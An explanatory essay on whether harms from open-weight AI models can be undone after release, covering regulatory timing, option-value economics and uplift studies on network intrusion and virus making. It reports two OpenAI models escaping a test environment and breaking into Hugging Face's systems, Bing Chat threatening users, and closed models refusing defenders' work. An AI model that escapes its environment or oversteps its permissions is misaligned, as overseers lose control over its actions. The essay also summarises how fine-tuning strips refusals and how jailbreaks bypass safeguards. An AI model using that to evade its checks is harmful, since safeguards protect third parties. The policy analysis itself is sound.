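# Can harm from open-weight AI models be remedied after release?

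## Open weights and wait-and-see regulation

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output, and nearly all of the model's abilities are then stored in that file. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it, so that anyone can download a copy. Publication helps researchers, small companies and countries that could never afford to train such a model. It is also irreversible, because a developer cannot delete copies on other people's machines. This is a problem for the common and respectable approach of leaving a new technology unregulated until evidence of danger appears, because that approach assumes that someone can still act on the evidence.

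### What a downloaded copy allows

One example of an open-weight model is GLM-5.2, a text model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The programmer Simon Willison tried it the day after its weights were released. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that it has 753 billion parameters, or weights, and takes up 1.51 terabytes, about two bytes per parameter. An ordinary external hard drive can hold that. Running the model is harder because it takes a server full of data-centre chips, but cloud companies rent those servers by the hour.

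Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, has download links on two hosting sites, instructions for running the model locally, and the names of two software packages for fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes, or speakers of a minority language might adapt it to their own. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, with little success so far. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

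Anyone with a copy can therefore run the model without anyone else knowing, change its behaviour, and pass on the changed version. For GLM-5.2, all of this is also legal. The MIT licence on the model's download page, *GLM-5.2*, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model, provided that they keep the copyright notice.

### Closed, open-weight and open source

A closed model is one that users can access only through a service its developer controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. Open-weight models differ sharply from all of these because anyone can download the weights.

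People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with the materials needed to rebuild it, but most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) proposed four labels to clear up the confusion.

| G7 label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
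|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | No restrictions on use |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, or a detailed description where sharing is impossible | No restrictions on use |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | No restrictions on use |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | May restrict use by purpose, region or business |

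The differences between these four labels hardly affect whether a model can be recalled, though they matter a lot to scientists studying why a model behaves as it does. In all four cases strangers already hold the weights, and a clause forbidding harmful use stops only people who respect licences. The useful definition of "open-weight" here is therefore the broad one, which covers any model with downloadable weights, including those with restrictive licences such as Meta's Llama models.

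### The controls that end at publication

The developer of a closed model can prevent misuse because every request goes through its servers, where a filter can inspect it before the model answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses small AI systems called classifiers to look for signs of a cyberattack in the request or the reply and block it. The developer can also keep records. Anthropic required customers of its model Fable 5 to accept 30 days of data retention so that staff could find and study successful attempts to get round the safeguards. The developer can also close an abusive customer's account, patch a newly discovered weakness for every user at once, and, as a last resort, switch the model off.

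Someone who runs a downloaded copy deals with none of these people. The request never leaves their hardware, so the developer has no log to read or account to close. A developer may bundle a content filter with the weights, and careless or unsophisticated users may leave it running, but the UK AI Security Institute concedes that disabling it is trivial. Patching fails too, because a developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the unsafe version has good reason not to. The spread, use and effects of open models are also difficult to know, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

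Two kinds of control survive release in weakened form. First, any safeguards the developer built into the weights are included in every copy. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals, but a model that never saw dangerous material in training is harder to corrupt. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, models trained without such material resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with defences added later. Second, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the files they hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to motivated people, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

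Closed models have safety problems too. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, in closed models from xAI and Google. But a lab can patch a closed model after a jailbreak, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, while Z.ai can protect only the service it hosts. A lab keeps this control only while the model's weights stay secret, because a thief who stole them could use them as freely as anyone who downloads an open model.

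A regulator can regulate a closed model by giving orders to one company. After the weights are published, that company may be willing to obey but unable to do what the regulator wants.

### Two releases in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, went to the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,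 Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, under protest. The government was worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

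Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a letter clearing Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers worldwide regained access on 1 July.

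According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government early access to test major new models and their safeguards, fast reporting of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presented these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work and partly its own proposals, so it is hard to tell how far they were conditions of reinstatement.

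In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Lawfare, 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser date the open release of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and treat it as a reply to Washington. On 13 June, however, Z.ai offered the model only to paying subscribers. It released the weights on 16 June, according to both Willison and NVIDIA's software catalogue. No one can train a model of that size overnight, so only the timing and marketing could have been a reply. By 17 June, the day after the weights were released, Willison could choose among nine providers of the model on a single marketplace, almost all charging the same price.

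If the Commerce Department had found an alarming flaw in GLM-5.2 that week, and Z.ai had been an American company eager to comply, Z.ai could have shut down its own service and removed its download page. But other providers would still have had the file and a licence to sell it, and private individuals who had downloaded it would still have had their copies. Nobody had shown GLM-5.2 to be as dangerous as Mythos 5, so the cases differ in demonstrated danger as well as in the developer's control over the model. But if GLM-5.2 had been as dangerous, an order like the one that emptied Anthropic's service in one evening would have achieved very little.

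In the Fable affair, Anthropic tested the Amazon finding on other models. All the models it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it holds, the government removed an ability from one closed service while people could still get it by downloading an open-weight model.

The affair also shows how easily mistakes can be corrected when a model is closed. If the government was wrong to intervene, it undid the error in under three weeks. It could also have reversed a mistaken decision to permit the release almost immediately.

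### The case for waiting

Wait-and-see regulation restricts a technology only after evidence of harm or danger has appeared. A worrying laboratory result would be enough evidence, even without a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* applies this approach to open models, arguing that governments should permit them by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

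The first argument for wait-and-see regulation is that people who write rules for a young technology have to guess which features will matter, and they often guess badly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the models that deserved special attention partly by size, at "tens of billions" of parameters. Within a year, Meta had released Llama 3 8B, which has only eight billion parameters but beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. A ban based on the order's definition would have covered the older, weaker model but not the newer one. Some AI tools for biological design, arguably a more serious worry than any chatbot, also fall below the threshold, with only a few hundred million parameters.

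A bad rule can also stay in force after the mistake behind it has been recognised. By then officials are administering it, and companies that have paid to comply may come to like it as a barrier to newcomers. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who generally favour regulating AI, accept that heavy-handed rules can "ossify" a fast-moving field and entrench the firms already in it. The quick reversal over Fable 5 is only partly reassuring, because it involved a directive from one department, whereas a statute has to be repealed by a legislature.

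A ban would also forgo benefits, including some for safety. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, when Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried first refused much of the work because their guardrails could not tell a defender from an attacker. Tech Policy Press reported that 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter that month warning Washington not to over-restrict open models. The signatories have money at stake, so the Hugging Face episode is better evidence than their letter, though it is only one case.

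### Collect, evaluate, act

The clearest official application of this thinking to open weights came under the Biden administration. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights, which Biden's executive order had called for. In its *Recommendations*, the agency judged that there was too little evidence about marginal risk (the danger a release adds to what already exists) either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. Advocates of early bans also have to answer the agency's point that prohibiting publication would cut off much of the evidence needed to decide whether prohibition was wise.

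NTIA proposed a procedure instead of a ban. The government would first collect evidence and keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, it would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. It would then compare the evidence with those thresholds, and consider acting if an indicator crossed its threshold and the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. The agency acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

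NTIA's approach is sensible administrative design and answers the objection that wait-and-see means doing nothing, but its third step has a problem. The strongest options were to ban a model's distribution, allow public access only through a hosted service, or require licences before release. All three work only while the weights are still private. NTIA acknowledged that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, removing it from circulation entirely "may be impossible", and that restrictions work best before then. It therefore wanted officials to watch closed models for early warning and use the months before open models caught up.

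The plan could wait for evidence about the technology in general, but it needed evidence about each model before release. If a warning comes by then, the government has its full range of options. A warning may instead come after copies are already in circulation, because a test missed the capability or an open model was the first to show it. The government then has far fewer options. NTIA mentioned orders to hosting platforms, controls on the physical materials an attacker would need, and hardening the likely targets. Others would add a ban on the model itself, though a Tech Policy Press writer who supports one admits that most people think it is unenforceable.

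## Deciding whether to wait when a release cannot be undone

A warning is most useful before publication, so whoever holds a model's weights must first decide whether to publish now or wait and learn more. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, beginning with whether to develop wild land. They found a good reason to delay an irreversible step, but delay helps only if the person waiting learns something and can still act on it. With open models, either condition can easily fail.

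### What an open option is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined how a planner should decide whether to develop land when development is permanent and the land's undeveloped value is not yet known. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later simplified the model to two periods. The planner can develop the land now, or leave it wild and choose again in the second period, when its undeveloped value is known.

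Suppose a dam would bring in 10 in the second period, and the wild valley will turn out to be worth either 2 or 14, with equal chances. The valley's average value is 8, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam and expects 10. A planner who waits will build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 2 and keep the valley if it is worth 14, for an average of 12. The difference of 2 is the option value of leaving the valley alone for one period. Waiting is better unless building early would bring in more than 2 extra during the first period.

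In general, if D is the second-period value of the developed land and W the value of the wild land, the option value is

E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing once the facts are in. The right-hand term is the result of choosing beforehand, on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns more can always ignore it. Nor does the result depend on disliking risk: a planner who cares only about average returns should still pay something to keep the option.

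Economists call the resulting preference for caution the irreversibility effect. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The original result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a particular set of weights is close to one.

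The requirement to learn matters more here. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to know more later. A company that keeps its model closed for six months but does not study it gives up the benefits of an earlier release without gaining the knowledge that would justify waiting.

### Waiting to regulate and waiting to release

"Wait and see" can mean two policies with nearly opposite effects on a government's options. The government can wait to regulate, which leaves developers free to publish in the meantime, or developers can wait to release, which keeps the weights private until there is some evidence about safety. Waiting to regulate is less flexible than it sounds, because each release during the wait permanently removes the option of keeping that model's weights private. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports waiting to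 release.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for governments in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he argues, they should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Keeping a model closed for a time preserves that option, but people forgo whatever they would have gained from the open model in the meantime. He proposes separate precautions against catastrophes, partly because people underestimate how bad a catastrophic loss would be.

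"Irreversible" has more than one meaning, though. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. He distinguishes a loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique, such as a species. Publishing weights always reduces flexibility, but it leads to an irreparable loss only if someone uses the model to do grave damage, which is a remote possibility for most open models so far. Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor reason to hold back a harmless model.

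The argument for waiting to regulate rests on a different worry, ignorance. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, it is so embedded in society that control is "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, partly blames groups that have grown up around the technology and have an interest in its continuing. Collingridge preferred decisions that people could correct if they turned out badly, and did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

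*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* disputes that this is a true dilemma and argues that one can do justice to both sides of the problem. But for a single open model, the timing is worse than Collingridge described. He had in mind a loss of control that takes years, as people build roads and factories around a new machine. A developer loses most control over a model on the day it publishes the weights, when hardly anyone has used them.

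Delay also means forgoing some knowledge, because people learn about a technology by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, which it can never scale back down. The firm learns both by doing, as the scale grows, and by waiting, as time passes. Its incentives are skewed because it captures a large share of the gains if the technology turns out well and bears too little of the harm if it turns out badly. A regulator knows less than the firm and cannot be sure how the firm learns.

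Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's safest policy, judged by its worst case, is a "speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator raises as its own information improves. Below the cap, the regulator neither restricts nor taxes the firm. A firm that chooses to go slower than the cap probably has bad news about the technology, and society benefits from its caution. Among the policies that are safest by this worst-case standard, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator will still want to carry out when the time comes.

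A speed limit suits a technology that can grow in steps. A developer can expand a closed service from a hundred testers to a million customers, but the weights are published all at once. The closest a developer can come to a gradual release is to open the service widely first and publish the weights later. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also includes only one firm, so no competitor can overtake the firm while it waits.

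### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on that last point. Its numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. It covers two periods of, say, six months each. If anyone can download the model, society gains 10 units of benefit per period. If people can reach it only through the developer's service, society gains 6, because some researchers, small companies and people with confidential data go without. There is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case people who have the weights will do 200 units of harm in the second period.

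Immediate release of the model brings benefits of 10 + 10 = 20 and an expected harm of 0.1 × 200 = 20, so its expected net benefit is zero.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the model closed for the first period, study it, and publish at the start of the second period unless the study finds a danger. Let q be the probability that the study catches a danger if there is one, and r the probability that a rival publishes equivalent weights anyway. Compared with immediate release, the closed period changes the total by

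−4 + 19q(1 − r)

The −4 is the benefit lost by waiting, since society gets 6 instead of 10 in the first period whether or not the model is dangerous. The 19 is the most that waiting can save. If the developer finds a danger, it shelves the model, so society avoids 200 of harm but gives up the second period's benefit of 10, a net gain of 190. The chance that the model is dangerous is one in ten, and a tenth of 190 is 19. Multiplying by q allows for dangers that the study misses, because the developer will publish those models anyway. Multiplying by 1 − r allows for rivals that publish equivalent weights. If one does, the public gets the same benefit and harm as if the developer had published, so finding the danger achieves nothing.

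| Share of dangers the study catches (q) | No rival (r = 0) | Rival as likely as not (r = 0.5) | Rival very likely (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −2.1 | −3.2 |
| 0.6 | +7.4 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| 1.0 | +15.0 | +5.5 | −0.2 |

With no rival, the closed period is worthwhile if the study catches more than about 21% of dangers, which is a modest requirement. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will publish, the study has to catch more than 42%. If that chance exceeds about 79%, even a perfect study cannot make up for the 4 lost by waiting.

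The case for waiting depends more on the value of closed access than on the rate of false alarms. If closed access were worth only 2 per period, the loss from waiting would be 8, and a developer with no rival would need to catch 42% of dangers, instead of 21%, to justify waiting. If the study wrongly flagged one safe model in ten as dangerous, the gain from waiting would fall by at most 0.9.

People find the probability of danger the hardest number to defend. Casper and his co-authors quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that there are no past data for calibrating predictions of this kind. A government can partly avoid this problem by asking how likely danger would have to be to justify waiting. If the study catches half of all dangers and there is an even chance that a rival will publish, that threshold is about 8%. If the possible harm is 2,000 instead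 of 200, it falls to 0.8%. A government that cannot say whether the true probability is 1% or 10% can still use these thresholds, provided it has some idea of how bad the harm could be.

The formula leaves out a third policy, never publishing. If closed access is safe and there is no rival, permanent closure is worth 6 + 6 = 12. That easily beats immediate release, and it also beats a closed period with a weak study. If the study catches half of all dangers and finds nothing, the probability of danger falls only from 10% to about 5%. Publishing would then still bring slightly more than 10 of expected harm for an extra benefit of 4. On these figures, publishing after a clean result makes sense only if the study catches more than four in five dangers.

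The example therefore fits a developer that intends to publish unless it finds a reason not to. AI Frontiers recommended much the same default to governments. A developer without that intention would keep the weights for longer. The prospect of a rival release also weakens the case for permanent closure, which loses its advantage over immediate release once the probability of a rival release passes 75%.

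### Whom a delay holds back

In reality r varies from one actor to another. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that keeping a model private delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train an imitation on the model's answers. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably can't do any of these things, so the delay may hinder defenders more than the most capable attackers.

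In Commey's main illustration, sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. He assumes these averages rather than measuring them. He also assumes that the chance of success stays constant over time, which gives attackers a 61% chance of having a substitute within a year and defenders a 50% chance. Amateur attackers, a separate group in his analysis, have few other routes to the capability, so an open release gives them nearly all of it at once.

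In the worked example, suppose a hostile state would do 150 of the 200 units of harm and amateurs would do the other 50. If the model were withheld, the state would have a 90% chance of getting a substitute and the amateurs a 10% chance. Withholding it would then prevent 15 units of expected harm from the state and 45 from the amateurs, so most of the benefit of waiting would come from stopping the amateurs, even though the state would do more harm with the model. Such chances are difficult to estimate for a real release, and someone could use a careless estimate to justify almost any decision.

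Commey also compares four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Publication becomes more favorable relative to permanent control as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. It may be the better choice above some threshold speed, but if amateur misuse is bad enough, or the irreversible loss large enough, permanent control is better however fast the attackers are.

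He then ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. Commey says these percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control came out best in 32.3% of cases when he widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. Since each of the four policies comes out best under some plausible-looking set of numbers, the exercise is better for rejecting blanket claims about which policy is best than for choosing one.

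*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports a result more favourable to delay. It uses a game between an attacker and a defender to analyse releases, including that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Giving the new model to the defender first was the best strategy across all the costs examined. But in that game the attacker stays one generation behind during the head start. This corresponds to the r = 0 column in the table above, where waiting looks good for almost any competent study.

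### Restrictions can also be irreversible

The calculation so far has assumed that a decision to wait can be reversed. But in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, warned that the effects of regulating AI development "may turn out to be impossible to undo". He was criticising a proposal for governments to set and enforce standards for developing the most powerful models, possibly through licences.

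Howard argues that people inside an AI company have a growing lead because they can fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, while everyone else gets a restricted service. In this argument, a licensing board would add a legal barrier to the technical one, and the companies it licensed would have every reason to influence it. If AI became extremely powerful, Howard thinks, those companies could end up stronger than any state, and a government that regretted its licensing law might by then be unable to repeal it.

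More ordinary costs can also be permanent. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that a policy's cost may be irreversible, for instance when companies buy equipment that has only one use. A start-up that closes because it could not get a licence will not reopen when the rule lapses. Researchers can often do a postponed study later, but a hospital that needed a private model during an emergency cannot use it once the emergency is over.

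Option value therefore favours whichever course is easier to reverse, which depends on the particular restriction, so it does not support regulation in general. During a six-month delay with a fixed end date, the public loses some benefit, but the developer can still decide whether to publish when it ends. A licensing system with its own staff, fees and protected companies is much harder to remove. Howard's warning therefore applies fully to licensing but only weakly to one short delay.

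The argument against waiting regains some force if delays become routine. If every leading model is available only through a company's service for its first year, outsiders are always a year behind, even though no single delay is permanent. The loss of 4 in the worked example then applies to every model, and the gap Howard describes between insiders and outsiders never closes. A government that requires closed periods should therefore consider their combined effect on competition, and should probably exempt models that add little to what people can already download.

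Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, would set a higher standard for blocking a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) accepts that publication is effectively irreversible and that release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". But he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that posed such a threat, though he thought one was only a matter of time.

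Buytaert's second condition is sound, and r represents it in the worked example. His demand for clear evidence is harder to accept for a short delay. In the example, a closed period can be worthwhile even when the model is 90% likely to be harmless and a rival has a 50% chance of publishing, which is not clear evidence of catastrophe. His standard suits a permanent block better, because a permanent block gives up all the benefits of openness.

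### Learning from one model for the next

It is too late to delay the release of GLM-5.2 or any other model already available to download. Governments may still learn a lot from these models. If criminals start using one in a new way, officials have evidence about stronger models that have not yet been released, and can ask the developers to hold them back. Wait-and-see regulation may therefore preserve control over a model's successor, though not over the model that supplied the evidence.

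This works well when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, harm shows up quickly, and society can absorb the first serious harm. It fails if the next model is released before anyone notices the problem, or if the first dangerous model is very dangerous, because a long run of safe releases will have given no warning. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to show how a good record can lead engineers to ignore warnings. They argue that the same could happen with AI if governments look only at harm that has already occurred.

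### How much evidence should a government demand?

Their article takes one side in a dispute over how much evidence AI regulation should require. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers had argued that a government pursuing "highly committal policy" should have strong evidence of the risks it means to address. They warned that major legislation passed without that understanding might do more harm than good. The parameter threshold in President Biden's executive order is an example of what worried them, because a small new model made it outdated within a year.

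Bommasani's later work makes clear that he was not recommending inaction. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count predictions and models as evidence, along with observed harm. They also note that early choices about governing a technology can shape its path for a long time, which applies equally to a decision not to regulate. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani argues that governments should speed up the production of evidence so that a shortage of it does not paralyse them.

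Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is systematically biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can readily test whether a model produces openly bigoted statements, but they have more trouble measuring subtle bias or effects on society. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers. If governments act only on this evidence, they will neglect harms that are underreported or hard to study.

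The article also describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues apply the same suspicion to Bommasani's group, noting that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the 2024 article did not list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the group's argument is wrong, and many people who have nothing to gain from the argument support it.

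The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels concerns process. Not knowing enough about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels now, because people learn from them what is in the food. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

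Casper and colleagues expect two objections to reporting rules. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They consider this burden light because the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. A small laboratory that publishes weights may find it heavier, and Howard's worry about entrenched firms applies to paperwork as well as to licences. The second objection is that reporting rules lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people that harsher rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

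The two camps disagree less about gathering evidence than the tone of their dispute suggests. They differ most over what should happen while the evidence is missing. Bommasani's group applied the phrase "highly committal" to government policy, but it also fits the release of open weights. Publishing the weights of a powerful model commits everyone permanently, whereas a rule that delays publication by six months commits the developer only for that time. If strong commitments need strong evidence, a developer about to publish such a model should have to supply some of it. A permanent ban on publication would need strong evidence too.

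The measures on Casper and colleagues' list also differ in how useful they are for open models. Registration, risk assessments and plans to reduce risk all produce information before publication, when a government can still use it to stop or delay a release. The rules on monitoring reports and shutdown procedures would achieve much less, because they rely on records and controls that a developer gives up when it publishes the model.

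## Estimating how much risk one release adds

A developer who has to supply evidence before publishing a model will usually find it easier to show that the model adds little to existing dangers than to show that it is harmless. If an attacker can already download something just as useful, one more set of permanent copies changes very little, and blocking the release would deprive the public of its benefits while preventing almost no harm. This is a good argument and the main reply to worries that a release cannot be reversed.

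The AI company Thinking Machines relied on a comparison with existing models when it released its Inkling models. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, people could already download comparable or stronger models in the dangerous fields it tested, and defenders were already dealing with them. The company did not think this comparison was enough by itself, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a dangerous ability easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

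### A framework in six steps

The standard version of this argument comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. Its six-step method for estimating marginal risk comes from computer security.

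The first step is to name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program, writing malware and breaking into a network are different tasks with different obstacles. This section uses two narrower threats as examples. In the first, a person with some security experience breaks into an organisation's internal network. In the second, a novice makes a dangerous virus from its published genetic sequence.

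The second and third steps describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. Network intruders have long had free tools such as Metasploit, and they need to find only one weakness. Defenders use several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws. In biology, much of the relevant information was online before language models existed. A novice would still have needed materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and some DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

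The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to this existing risk. The fifth is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own provisional assessments, made in early 2024, they thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of real people without consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done so. The framework therefore does not always favour openness. It leaves out the benefits of a release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it cannot assess threats that nobody has thought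 of.

### Breaking into a network

The best recent evidence on the first threat comes from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant. The assistant ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model they chose partly because its safeguards rarely interrupted this kind of work. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

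| Result | With the model | Without any language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by the severity of weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the assistant scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score, 158, went to someone working without one. The same model running with no human help scored 76 but never got into the internal network, so the combination of person and model mattered for the deeper part of the attack.

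These large effects come from having a language model at all, and the release of this particular one may have added much less. Most people in the field already use such tools. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 95% of the 167 respondents had used one for penetration testing in the past year. To find out what DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added, the experiment would have needed a third group using the best open model available before it. If that group had averaged 60, the release would have added about 6 points rather than 39.

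Kapoor and colleagues were fairly optimistic about defence against the related threat of AI tools that find software flaws, because defenders can run the same tools on their own systems, which they know better than an attacker does. But this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access. If a developer published the weights of a comparable model without giving defenders early access first, attackers would get it on the same day as defenders, and the low 2024 estimate of added risk would no longer be reliable.

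### Making a virus

For the biological threat, the results depend heavily on whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

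Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known sequence. Half the participants could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half could use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the models were a reasonable stand-in for open models of the same ability.

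Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

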